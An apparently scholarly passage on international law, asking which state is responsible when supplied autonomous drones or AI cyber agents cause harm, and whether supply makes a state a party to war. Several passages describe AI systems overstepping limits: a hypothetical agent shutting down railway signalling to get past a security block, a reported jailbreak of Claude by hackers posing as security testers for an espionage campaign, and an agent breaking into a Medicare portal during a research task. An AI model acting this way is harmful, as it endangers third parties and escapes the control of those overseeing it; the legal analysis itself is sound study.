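Pacholska proposes treating the machine as an agent of the state and applying the rules on state organs to it. The International Law Commission often wrote of "organs or agents" in its commentary without defining agents. In a 1949 opinion about injuries to people working for the United Nations, the International Court of Justice had already defined a UN agent broadly, as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that would prevent extending it to objects. She offers the idea as law that states might adopt and acknowledges that nobody has used it in practice. She also confines it to state responsibility, so the machine would gain no moral or legal standing of its own. At present, international law makes states answer for their objects only under special regimes, such as the one for space objects.

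The fairness argument is weaker than it looks. Attributing a launch to the state does not convict the person who ordered it, and Pacholska herself stresses that state responsibility does not require fault. If the commander did everything humanitarian law requires, there may be no breach, and changing the rules on attribution would not obviously create one.

*Autonomous intelligent agents in cyber offence* (Guarino, 2013) had made a similar suggestion for software at a conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. According to Gaeta, who quotes him at length, Guarino feared that an agent might exceed its assigned tasks and do something that amounts to a use of force. He suggested recognising such programs as "state agents", both for attribution and for deciding whether an enemy may target them. Signatures or watermarks in their code would distinguish military programs from civilian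 ones.

The watermark is the weak part of this. States usually hide their role in offensive cyber operations, and one that wanted to avoid responsibility could leave the mark out. Investigators would then have to trace the program to the people who sent it, and once they had, they would have an ordinary case under Article 4 and no need for the new category.

Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), doubts that the present rules can support any proposal of this kind. He reads the Articles' references to organs, entities and groups of persons as references to the human beings behind them. Jaemin Lee had argued that a state could give an AI system the status of an organ, because Article 4 identifies a state's organs by its internal law. Gupta replies that the commission wrote the Articles when autonomous AI was still science fiction, and that Pacholska offers no legal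 basis for the change. That is a little harsh, since she cites the commission's phrase and the 1949 opinion, though both concerned people. He also misreads Boutin when he writes that she "absolves" the state when a machine is beyond control, because she suggested Article 8 so that the state would not escape responsibility.

Gupta's own solution relies on states' duties to prevent harm. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states, and it must protect human rights at home. If a machine went rogue, the state would answer for its own failure to prevent the damage. As the Verfassungsblog article acknowledges, these duties require only diligence, and the rule on cross-border harm largely concerns physical consequences, so it fits cyber operations poorly. Relying on these duties for a weapon that the army itself launched would also weaken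 the state's responsibility, because the state could defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

### A malfunction, a drifting system and an agent that exceeds its task

Suppose that a sensor breaks in flight and the drone dives into the petrol station instead of a truck. For Gaeta, this is still an attack by the state whose soldiers launched the drone, just as it would be if a shell fell short. Boutin would reach the same result based on the decision to launch. Treating the drone as an agent adds nothing here, because a sensor failure is hardly an act of the drone.

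The state might plead force majeure instead. Under Article 23, an irresistible force or unforeseen event excuses a breach if it is beyond the state's control and makes compliance materially impossible, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, while an overlooked design fault may breach the duty in Additional Protocol I to review new weapons. Gaeta thinks that an autonomous weapon's unintended attack would not easily meet the conditions for force majeure. Her view becomes more persuasive as armies learn how these systems fail. Buchan lists some known causes of failure: poor training data, surroundings unlike those in training, jamming, and stickers that make a civilian object look like a military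 one. An army that fields a drone despite these known weaknesses has accepted at least part of the risk.

A system drifts when its performance changes after deployment, either because conditions no longer match its training or because it goes on learning. Suppose the drones update their target recognition after every night's strikes. Within two months they are attacking fuel tankers as military supplies, and then petrol stations, although nobody programmed them to do so. The officer who now orders a launch is using a weapon that nobody has tested in its present form. On Gaeta's approach, the launch is still the state's act. But Boutin's approach directs attention to the people who chose a weapon that keeps learning and did not test it again. She argues that states have legal duties while they develop or buy military AI, and that diligence involves testing, audits and continued monitoring.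 A state can breach those duties before the system has harmed anyone.

Jody Prescott, in NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings* (2013), places responsibility on the last person to authorise a specific activity. Prescott adds that this is fair only if the system continues to behave predictably, which is less safe to assume as systems grow more complex and run for longer without human intervention. An officer who did not know that a system's behaviour had drifted may therefore have a good defence to a personal charge. The state cannot rely on that officer's ignorance, because any army engineers who noticed the drift and defence officials who skipped a test are also its organs.

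Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, reaches a similar result through foreseeability. If a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, he would treat the harm from its predictable behaviour as a foreseeable effect of the deployment. He cites Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems and then spread beyond them. His standard seems sensible, but it helps decide whether a state breached an obligation, for example whether an attacker took feasible precautions, and the rules on attribution contain no such condition.

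The hardest case is an AI agent that exceeds its task. Suppose a military unit tells an agent to copy files from the enemy's railway network. When a security control blocks it, the agent shuts down the signalling system to get past the control, and two passenger trains collide. Gaeta's argument applies easily to drones because launching a drone is already an attack. In this case, nobody decided to attack. Sending the agent into the network is plainly the state's act, but it is less clear whether the shutdown is part of that act or only a consequence of it.

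If it is a consequence, the result depends on which obligation applies. For the ban on the use of force, Buchan concludes from state practice that a state need not have intended to use force, although the question of causation remains. A breach of the rule against directing attacks at civilians would be harder to show, because nobody directed one. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians is easier to apply, since it covers military operations generally. A unit that gives an agent wide access to a railway's systems without limiting what it may switch off has probably not taken such care.

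Treating the agent as an organ would give a quicker answer, because Article 7 would then make the shutdown itself the state's conduct even though it went beyond the agent's instructions. Pacholska's and Guarino's idea would help most here. As the law stands, Article 7 reaches only the officials who approved the operation, as Gupta points out, and they did not exceed their authority. The drawback for states is that they would answer for whatever the software did, including things an enemy had tricked it into doing. Marques would hold them responsible for much of this anyway. He would not excuse a state that failed to guard against well-known tricks, such as feeding a system false data, and would make an exception only for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation.

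### What the choice changes for a single state

When one state builds, owns and uses a system, classifying it as a weapon, agent or organ rarely decides whether its conduct is attributable to that state, because the people involved at each stage usually act for the state. The classification can affect whether the state has breached its obligations, especially when someone has made a mistake.

In an example from Pacholska, villagers fleeing an attack at night carry machetes for protection and approach a military base, where an automatic gun system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander authorises the system to fire after consulting human sentries, who also believe the group is hostile. Pacholska thinks it defensible to call this an honest and reasonable mistake, and therefore not a breach of the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. She relies partly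 on the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 looked for an intention to target civilians, and on the positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Gaeta disagrees because, in her view, even an honest and reasonable mistake does not affect whether an attack on civilians broke the rule. In Pacholska's other version, the system fires without any human check. That is a breach because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target, and it is the state's breach because the commander fielded the system.

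If the gun system counted as an organ, Pacholska's defence of mistake would be difficult to apply, because software probably has no honest belief for a court to examine. The court might ask instead whether a well-designed system could have made the same error, but no treaty contains that standard. Classifying the system as a weapon avoids the problem, since the court can ask what the commander and the designers knew and could have checked. The classification would matter much more if a second state were involved. If a supplied drone counted as the supplier's organ, the supplier might be responsible for an attack that the recipient's soldiers launched, and might perhaps become a party to their war.

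## Whose conduct it is, the supplier's or the recipient's

Before the strike on the petrol station, the supplier's engineers taught the drones what to look for, and the recipient's soldiers sent them out. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no special rule for supplied weapons, so the neighbour would have to check whether any of the general rules on attribution makes the strike the supplier's conduct, either instead of the recipient's or alongside it.

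### When the recipient's soldiers launch it

Under Article 4, the launch is the recipient's conduct because the recipient's soldiers are its organs, whoever built the drones. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for cyber weapons in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. In their view, autonomy makes only individual responsibility uncertain.

The recipient cannot avoid this result by leaving a drone unit formally outside its army. In its commentary on Article 4, the International Law Commission wrote that a state is responsible for the conduct of a body that in fact acts as its organ, even if the state's own law denies the body that status.

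Article 8 is mainly about private people rather than another state's soldiers. A separate rule, Article 17, covers one state directing another, and the commission explains it in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*. A state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it had committed it. A supplier whose generals were running the recipient's drone campaign might meet this test, but one that only sells drones and offers advice does not.

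### Why design is not enough

Boutin looks for the human decisions behind an attack. In her cases, a single state develops and uses the system. If the developers work for a foreign government, the same reasoning could lead back to that government as the supplier.

But attribution connects a state to a particular piece of conduct, and the engineers designed a drone. If they work for the supplier's defence ministry, the design and the delivery are the supplier's conduct, and the supplier may have to answer for either if it broke an obligation. The attack is a separate act, which other people carried out later, after deciding whether to launch, when, and over which town. Gaeta's account leads to the same conclusion, since the soldiers were performing the recipient's functions when they launched the drones.

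In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out, the court held that even financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operation as a whole did not make their attacks the conduct of the United States. If choosing a force's actual targets does not make its attacks the supplier's conduct, choosing the categories of object that a drone will recognise is unlikely to.

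The comparison is imperfect because the contras could disregard US instructions, whereas a drone runs its code. The engineers' choices therefore determine the drone's behaviour in flight more firmly than any foreign adviser could. But they don't determine whether anyone launches it or whether the search area contains petrol stations. Similarly, the factory that makes an exported landmine sets the pressure that detonates it, but the army that lays it chooses the field.

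The result would change if the supplier had hidden something in the design, such as an instruction to attack a third country's consulate whenever the drones flew near one. The recipient's soldiers would then launch the drones without knowing about the instruction, and it would be hard to deny that the attack was the supplier's own.

A similar question arises for individuals, because a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports the conclusions of an expert workshop on AI in cyber operations, held by American and Dutch military academics in November 2025. Most participants agreed that people stop taking a direct part in hostilities once they no longer control or oversee a tool, even if they developed it. They compared the developer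 to a civilian who has planted a roadside bomb and left. This rule concerns when an enemy may attack a person, so it does not decide attribution, but the majority was similarly reluctant to treat a machine's later operation as its maker's continuing act.

### When a company runs the system

Private companies make many of these systems and sometimes keep running them for the buyer. Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the state's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is acting in that capacity. The commission called this category narrow, and its examples include security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

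If the recipient authorised the manufacturer's staff to launch the drones, the strikes would be the recipient's conduct, because attacking an enemy in war is plainly a governmental activity. This would hold even if the staff decided for themselves when to launch, because Article 5 does not require the state to control how a company uses its discretion.

The manufacturer's home state has probably licensed the export, but the commission wrote that permission under general regulation does not confer public authority. Owning the manufacturer does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's either. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. It did attribute a company's conduct to Iran when the government had used its control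 to achieve a particular result. So if a government orders its own arms company to deliver drones, the delivery is the government's act, but the attacks that follow are still the recipient's.

### When the supplier lends an AI agent

Suppose instead that the supplier's cyber command lends the recipient an AI agent for a month, to work inside the enemy's military networks. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal and the organ exercises the borrower's governmental authority, its conduct counts as the borrower's alone.

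The commission set demanding conditions for this. The person or body lent must be an organ of the lending state. It must act with the borrower's consent, under its authority and for its purposes. It must also work with the borrower's own machinery and under its "exclusive direction and control", without instructions from the lending state. Seconded judges meet these conditions even if their home state still pays them. So did a British consul in Persia who lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate, and an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the loss. Troops sent to help another state do not meet the conditions if they stay under their own command. Nor did the Swiss police who worked in Liechtenstein with its consent, because Swiss law alone governed them and they were exercising Swiss authority.

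An AI agent is not a state organ under current law, so Article 6 does not apply to it directly. There is also little need for it to apply, because the recipient's officers give the agent its tasks and their conduct is the recipient's under Article 4. Article 6 would become important only if a court accepted Pacholska and Guarino's idea of treating military AI as part of the state that owns it. The agent would then start out as the supplier's organ, and everything it did on loan would remain the supplier's conduct unless the loan met the commission's conditions.

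Most loans of AI agents would probably fail the test of exclusive control. The agent may run on the supplier's servers and follow the supplier's standing instructions, such as never to enter a hospital's network and to report each action to the supplier. Developers usually build agents so that the owner's rules outrank the user's. When the commission debated the draft in 1974, Taslim Elias, a Nigerian jurist, said that lending an organ transferred the power to control it. A borrower does not have full control if the lender's rules override its instructions.

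The supplier has a reasonable argument here. A ban on entering hospital networks limits the mission but does not direct it, and if both states agreed to the ban beforehand, it looks like a term of the loan. This argument is weaker if the supplier can send new instructions during an operation. The agent would then be acting on the joint instructions of two states, and the commission's view is that when a state organ does this, its conduct is attributable to both.

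The analogy could therefore leave suppliers worse off for being careful. A supplier that kept control only to prevent abuse would lose the benefit of Article 6 and might be responsible for everything the agent did. If the law instead treats the agent as a tool, each state is responsible for what its own people told the agent to do, which seems fairer and does not discourage suppliers from restricting how the agent is used.

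Article 6 applies directly to military operators who come with a system. If they take orders only from the recipient, their conduct is the recipient's. If their own headquarters can still overrule those orders, their conduct remains the supplier's. Civilian technicians are usually outside the article, because the commission noted that advisers sent under technical assistance programmes are not normally state organs.

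### When both states are responsible

The International Law Commission (2001) accepted that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible, but may not recover more in compensation than the damage it suffered. A state that has paid may have a claim against the others.

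For a supplied system, this would require something like a joint drone unit, in which officers of both states choose the search areas and authorise the launches. The neighbour could then bring its claim against either state. The commission relied on a case brought by Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia had administered on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. Nauru sued only Australia, and the International Court of Justice let the claim proceed, but left open whether Australia would owe the full amount or only a share. The treaty on damage from space objects is clearer. For some collisions, it makes two launching states jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the whole sum from either.

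Without joint conduct of this kind, the recipient is responsible for the strike and the supplier for any breach it committed by supplying the drone. These would be separate wrongful acts, even though they involve the same drone.

### When the recipient is an armed group

If the supplier gives the drones to rebels, there is no recipient state to answer for the launch. The commission treats rebels' conduct as private unless one of the other rules connects it to a state. Under Article 10, if the rebels become the government or found a new state, their earlier conduct counts as that state's. The families of the people killed at the petrol station might then have a claim against the new government if the rebellion succeeded, but no state to claim against if it failed. Whether the strike can count as the supplier's therefore matters much more when the drones go to rebels.

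A state that wants the drones it supplies to be useful will also tend to send trainers and technicians. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2022), an article from the University of Amsterdam, argues that armed groups still depend mainly on states for sophisticated weapons and need know-how as well as hardware. Rebel forces in Sudan, Mozambique and Angola acquired powerful arms that they lacked the expertise to use to full effect. The article notes, however, that humanitarian law does not expressly require a state to train recipients or to review a weapon that it intends only to transfer.

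International courts have given two main answers to how much involvement is enough.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice first considered whether the United States controlled the contras so thoroughly that all their conduct counted as done on its behalf. It found no clear evidence of this, despite heavy US subsidies. It then held that to make the United States responsible for particular violations, Nicaragua would have to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The court found the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for the contras' conduct in general.

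The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a lower threshold in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić. It had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army's war against the Bosnian government was international, because the charges depended on it. The judges held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group, the test the ICRC uses, for the group's conduct to count as the state's. The state must help plan and supervise the group's operations, but it need not direct each one. The judges reasoned that a group with a chain of command does not need separate instructions for every act.

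The International Court of Justice responded in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It asked whether the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys, was attributable to Yugoslavia, whose legal identity Serbia had continued. The court found that the Bosnian Serb army was not completely dependent on Belgrade, and that Belgrade had not given the instructions for the massacre or exercised effective control over it. The court rejected overall control as a test of responsibility because it would make states answer for far more than their own conduct. But it accepted that the test might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, and said that the two questions need not have the same answer.

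The two tests can give different results for the same supplier. Suppose its officers help the rebels plan their whole drone campaign but have no part in the launch that hits the petrol station. On the ICRC's approach, the supplier has overall control and is in an international armed conflict with the government the rebels are fighting. Yet the strike may not be attributable to the supplier. This is awkward, because the conflict became international on the ground that the rebels were in some sense fighting for the supplier. The court's answer makes sense if the aim of classification is to find which rules protect people in the fighting. A broad test suits that aim, and it need not decide who is responsible for every breach.

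Autonomy may make effective control a little easier to establish in one situation. The commission wrote that a state which gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. For such cases it distinguished conduct incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. Suppose the supplier's officers tell a rebel unit to attack a fuel depot tonight with the drones, and one drone hits a petrol station next door. No rebel chose to exceed the instructions, and such drones sometimes hit the wrong target, so the strike looks incidental to the mission the supplier ordered. If the supplier also had effective control of the operation, the strike would be attributable to it even if it were not incidental.

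### Control over the drones and control over the group

A supplier can also keep some control over the drones, for example by limiting where they fly, changing their target data or switching them off. But Article 8 concerns control over people, and the rebels, who also have other weapons, still decide whom to fight, when to attack and whether to use the drones at all.

The 2007 judgment suggests that a supplier's power to cut off support is not enough to make the recipient's conduct its own. The court accepted that Belgrade gave the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing it would have greatly limited their options. It still found that the Bosnian Serbs had kept some real independence. A switch that disables the drones lets the supplier withdraw support faster, but gives it no say in how the rebels use them in the meantime.

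A supplier could keep more control by making the drones stop working unless it sends a new code each month. The group would then be more dependent, but everything it did would become the supplier's conduct only if that dependence were complete. A group with rifles, mortars and its own commanders would not be completely dependent. If the supplier sent the code only after approving the search area and target type for each mission, the case for effective control would be much stronger, because no mission could go ahead without its approval. Effective control would still not be certain, since permitting a mission is less than directing it, and a court would probably look for evidence that the supplier had changed the plans. If the supplier's own officers enter the targets, their conduct is the supplier's under Article 4, so there is no need to prove control over the group.

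A switch that the supplier never uses can still matter under other rules. In the same judgment, the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did not use it. Serbia was responsible for this failure, not for the killings. Whether a supplier has a comparable duty to prevent less extreme violations is a question about responsibility for assistance.

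### An attack that hackers ran through a company's agent

Two recent incidents show how far these rules are from making a state responsible for every AI agent that its companies build.

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

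The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The hackers had persuaded the model to help by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

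The attacks were the hackers' conduct, so the first state to consider is China. The security industry's label "state-sponsored" does not meet any test in the Articles. If the hackers are members of a Chinese ministry or the army, Article 4 applies. If they are contractors, someone has to show that China instructed them, or directed or controlled the operation. Showing that China gave them money and equipment would not be enough. Claude's large share of the work makes no difference, because the hackers remained in charge of the campaign.

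The United States is the developer's home state, but it is hard to find any rule that would make it responsible for the attacks. Anthropic is not a state organ. Article 5 does not apply because selling access to a coding agent is a commercial activity, and nothing suggests that American officials instructed the company or the hackers. Anthropic retained control over its product, but it did so as a private company, and it used that control to end the attacks by banning the accounts as it found them over ten days.

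A rule that made the developer's state responsible would also have strange results, because a single break-in could make several states responsible that knew nothing about it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers already divide their work between models from different vendors, and cite a breach of Mexican government and water systems in which the attacker used both OpenAI's models and Claude. They also expect attackers to run open-source models on their own computers, where no developer could see or stop them.

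### An attack that nobody ordered

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it reached both public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account, the agent reached four government systems. It had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

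OpenAI says it discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier training and testing. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it told the Australian government by emailing a public inbox. The government then took another five days to alert its cyber intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the delays and worries within the government.

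No hacker was involved this time. The company that built the agent was also running it, so the distance between designer and later user that protects most suppliers was missing. But OpenAI is a private company, and the break-in can be its conduct without being that of the United States. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), Australian officials said the agent was working on a health research task. Health research is not an exercise of governmental authority, and there is no sign that an American agency ordered it. If a US government department had been running the same agent, Article 4 would have applied to the department's staff, and the next question would have been whether the break-in breached an obligation to Australia.

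The United States could still be responsible for failing to act if it knew that someone was using its territory to harm Australia. This would be hard to argue for June, because even OpenAI, by its own account, did not yet know.

### A proposal for three levels of attribution

Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that investigators examine autonomous cyber operations at three levels and treat the findings as independent of one another. They illustrate the levels with known cases. NotPetya, a malware attack in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it. Volt Typhoon is a campaign against American infrastructure that US officials attribute to China. The last column applies the levels to the invented drone strike.

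| Level | What investigators must show | Malik and colleagues' example | The supplied drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Several independent pieces of forensic evidence point to a system under the state's effective control | NotPetya: shown for Russia | The code points to the supplier, but the recipient had control |
| Operational | A record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system | Stuxnet: not shown, because no such record is public | The recipient's drone unit |
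| Command | The commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use | Volt Typhoon: impossible to show on public evidence | The recipient's officers, if anyone |

An investigator who finds the supplier's code in a drone's wreckage has learned who made the drone, but not who used it to attack. Malik and colleagues note that even tracing a cyber operation to a government's own infrastructure is usually not enough to show that the government was behind it. More caution is needed when the government has given copies of its software to others.

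However, the proposal sets too strict a test for state responsibility. Article 4 does not require anyone to identify the unit or commander, as long as the evidence shows that some organ of the state acted. The command level comes from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and concerns individual guilt, which state responsibility does not depend on. Malik and colleagues themselves think the command level will often be hard to meet, because a system working at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

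Nayak and colleagues, an overlapping group, have drafted treaty language with a simpler rule. A state that authorises the deployment of an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for the harm the system causes within its authorisation, whether or not a person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system scored above a set threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Present law has no such exception for a state's own forces. The draft would make the recipient of a supplied system responsible, since the recipient authorises the deployment. It has no rule for the supplier's engineers, who may have written the limits.

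## Whether autonomy changes the rule that arms supply alone does not make a party

The recipient's soldiers launched the drone that hit the petrol station, so the strike is the recipient's conduct. But the supplier built the drones and handed them over, and a state can become a party to a war by helping with someone else's attacks. The simplest case is a completed transfer, in which the supplier delivers the two hundred drones with their software and a manual, and afterwards sends no updates, receives no data and cannot switch them off.

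Supplying ordinary weapons does not by itself make a state a party to a war. Western governments have taken this position on their arms for Ukraine, and the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt agreed in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), though he added that support can at some point make a state a party. Wentker writes that the kind of weapon makes no difference. That would cover autonomous drones, but he was discussing arms for Ukraine and did not examine whether the remark holds for weapons that select their own targets. His Oxford thesis is a little more cautious, saying that weapons supplies will "usually" not make the supplier a party. No court appears to have decided the question for autonomous weapons, and no government seems to have taken a public position on it, so the rest of this section is mostly inference from the tests for party status.

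### The argument for ordinary weapons

On Wentker's test, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state joins an existing war only through acts that are directly connected to harm to the enemy.
2. A weapon harms the enemy only when someone uses it.
3. The recipient decides whether and how to use it.
4. So a state that only supplies the weapon does not become a party.

On the narrow view, a state can join a war only by using force, so delivering a drone does not make it a party, however the drone works. Autonomy can therefore matter only on the view that some kinds of help are enough to make a state a party.

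The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities supports the first two steps. It treats the design, production and shipment of weapons, like road building, as part of the general war effort, even though an army may be unable to fight without such work. This work builds the capacity to cause harm but does not itself cause harm. The ICRC had a special reason to draw the line there, because a wider test would have exposed much of the civilian population to attack. That reason applies less strongly to states, so the guidance supports the argument only by analogy.

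The rule is also fairly recent. According to Wentker, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius counted anyone who supplied an army with things directly useful for war among the enemy. About a century later, Christian Wolff said the same of states that sent troops or money. Alberico Gentili, who taught at Oxford, had argued the opposite, noting that the Queen of England often supplied arms for use against Spain. His position served his own government's interests. As late as 1952, Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard English textbook, listed paying subsidies among the acts that could make a state a belligerent. The modern rule rests on how states have behaved since then, especially in the Iran–Iraq war and in Ukraine. States could decide to treat autonomous weapons differently, but there is no sign that they have.

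Nothing changes if the recipient is a rebel group, because equipping such a group does not give a state overall control of it.

### The supplier's part in choosing the target

The objection is that the recipient of an autonomous weapon does not make the whole decision. Suppose an intelligence officer in the supplier's capital looks at an image from the front and tells the recipient that it shows an enemy truck. Wentker and colleagues regard locating and verifying a target as part of the military operation against it, so the officer's work may make her state a party. An autonomous drone's software, trained by the supplier's engineers, does much the same job when it compares a camera image with what it learned in training. It seems odd that a state could join a war by having a person confirm the target but not by building a machine that confirms it.

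The way armed forces select targets helps show how much of the choice the supplier makes. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure as a series of steps that narrow the set of possible targets. Governments decide which kinds of target the staff may consider. Analysts then find and study candidates, reviewers check that each one is lawful, and commanders rank those that remain. Before firing, the crew must confirm that they are looking at the approved target. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only some tasks near the end, such as matching sensor data against a predefined profile.

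A state that buys a finished drone may only be able to choose from target categories that the manufacturer has already trained the software to recognize, and it may not know how the software distinguishes a military truck from a civilian fuel tanker. The supplier has therefore made a small contribution to selecting targets, although lawyers usually assume that the weapon's operators define the target profile.

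### Mines, torpedoes and loitering munitions

Manufacturers helped determine what their weapons would hit long before they used AI. An influence mine explodes when its sensors detect a passing ship. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship's noise or its sonar echo. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles an area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it.

| Weapon | What the maker settles | What the user decides |
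| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence sea mine | Which magnetic, sound or pressure signals its sensors can detect | Where to lay it, when to arm it and, on many models, how sensitive to make it |
| Homing torpedo | How it distinguishes a ship from the sea around it | When to fire it, and at which ship or into which area |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Which radar signals it can recognise | When to launch it and where it searches |
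| The drones in the invented case | What the software accepts as a truck | When to launch them and which area they search |

The ICRC already counts mines and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapon systems. Most torpedoes are a less clear case, because the crew normally fires at a ship it has found. But early acoustic torpedoes could turn towards a different ship, including the submarine that fired them.

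States have not understood building a target profile into an exported weapon as making them parties to the buyer's wars. If it did, a state that sold sea mines to a foreign navy would become a party to that navy's next war as soon as a ship struck one. In the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Azerbaijan used the Harop, a later Israeli relative of the Harpy. Armenia recalled its ambassador from Israel over the arms sales, but it does not appear to have made a legal claim that Israel was a party. The example is imperfect because an operator can watch through the Harop's camera and choose the target.

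A navy that lays a mine knows roughly what will set it off, but soldiers who launch a drone with a trained model rely on a choice they cannot fully inspect. This is a reason to doubt whether they should launch the drone, but it does not give the supplier any part in the launch.

### Why the supplier takes no part in the attack

Engineers who train software to recognise trucks are like an instructor who teaches the recipient's gunners to recognise enemy vehicles from photographs, and giving gunners that kind of general training does not make a state a party. The engineers do their work months before anyone plans an attack, whereas the intelligence officer confirms that a particular vehicle is an enemy truck so that the recipient can attack it.

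The recipient's officers still decide when and where to launch. The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to carry out an attack, even when a machine finds the target, and that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the recipient's soldiers began the attack on the petrol station. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins. Its view is meant to keep commanders accountable, so it does not settle who is a party to the war.

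Sari takes a different position, which gives the objection some support. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Sari argues that this duty continues until the system has identified the particular person or object it will strike. On this view, software that the supplier wrote does some of the checking after launch. But Sari divides the task between the operator and the machine and gives the manufacturer no part in it. The objection would also need a rule that whoever trained a machine takes part in each of its later decisions, and no court or scholar writing on party status has proposed one.

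The supplier's best argument against being a party is that it has no share in decisions about particular operations, which Wentker requires before a state can be a co-party. A government that learns of a strike only after it happens did not help decide on it. This argument does not depend on how much of the targeting the software does, so it would still hold for a far more capable drone.

The argument that the supplier lacks the required knowledge is less secure. Wentker and colleagues require a state that gives military assistance to know how its partner uses that assistance, and they connect this knowledge to specific hostilities. The supplier knows that the drones will kill people in the war, but not that they will attack a given town on a given night. But the more specialised a weapon is, the more its supplier knows about its future use. A state that delivers drones able to attack only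 trucks can predict fairly well what they will do. A government also should not escape the test merely by avoiding information.

The objection also faces a practical difficulty. Wentker argues that the criteria for party status must work for people applying them during a war, with little time or evidence. If party status depended on how much of the choice of target was built into the software, an enemy commander would need to examine the code to know whether the supplier's soldiers were lawful targets.

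### A model trained for this war

A recipient might send the supplier six months of footage from the front, which the supplier's engineers use to train the drones to recognize this enemy's vehicles, including their camouflage. Wentker and colleagues exclude the "general supply" of weapons from the conduct that makes a state a party, but drones trained for one enemy are no longer a very general supply. They also treat closeness in time and place to the harm as relevant, though not decisive, and a model made for one front in one war is closer to the fighting than a standard drone.

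The supplier may also have taken some part in decisions. If its engineers and the recipient's staff agreed which vehicles the drones should attack first, that looks like a decision about how to fight the war, and Wentker says strategic decisions can show co-ordination. But co-ordination is only half of his test, and the model still does not belong to any particular operation, just as an anti-tank missile designed to defeat this enemy's armour does not. The supplier is therefore probably not a party, though this is an inference and a closer case than the catalogue drone.

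The result could change if the supplier put the locations of particular targets into the drones. For example, the software might arrive with the coordinates of twelve fuel depots, which the supplier's intelligence service found and checked for a planned attack. Those coordinates are targeting intelligence, even though they come inside a weapon. Wentker and colleagues write that intelligence need not arrive in real time to make a state a party. If the two governments had worked out the list together, the supplier could become a party even if it had no contact with the drones after delivery. Autonomy would matter little here, because the same list on paper would have the same effect.

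### A swarm that chooses its own time and place

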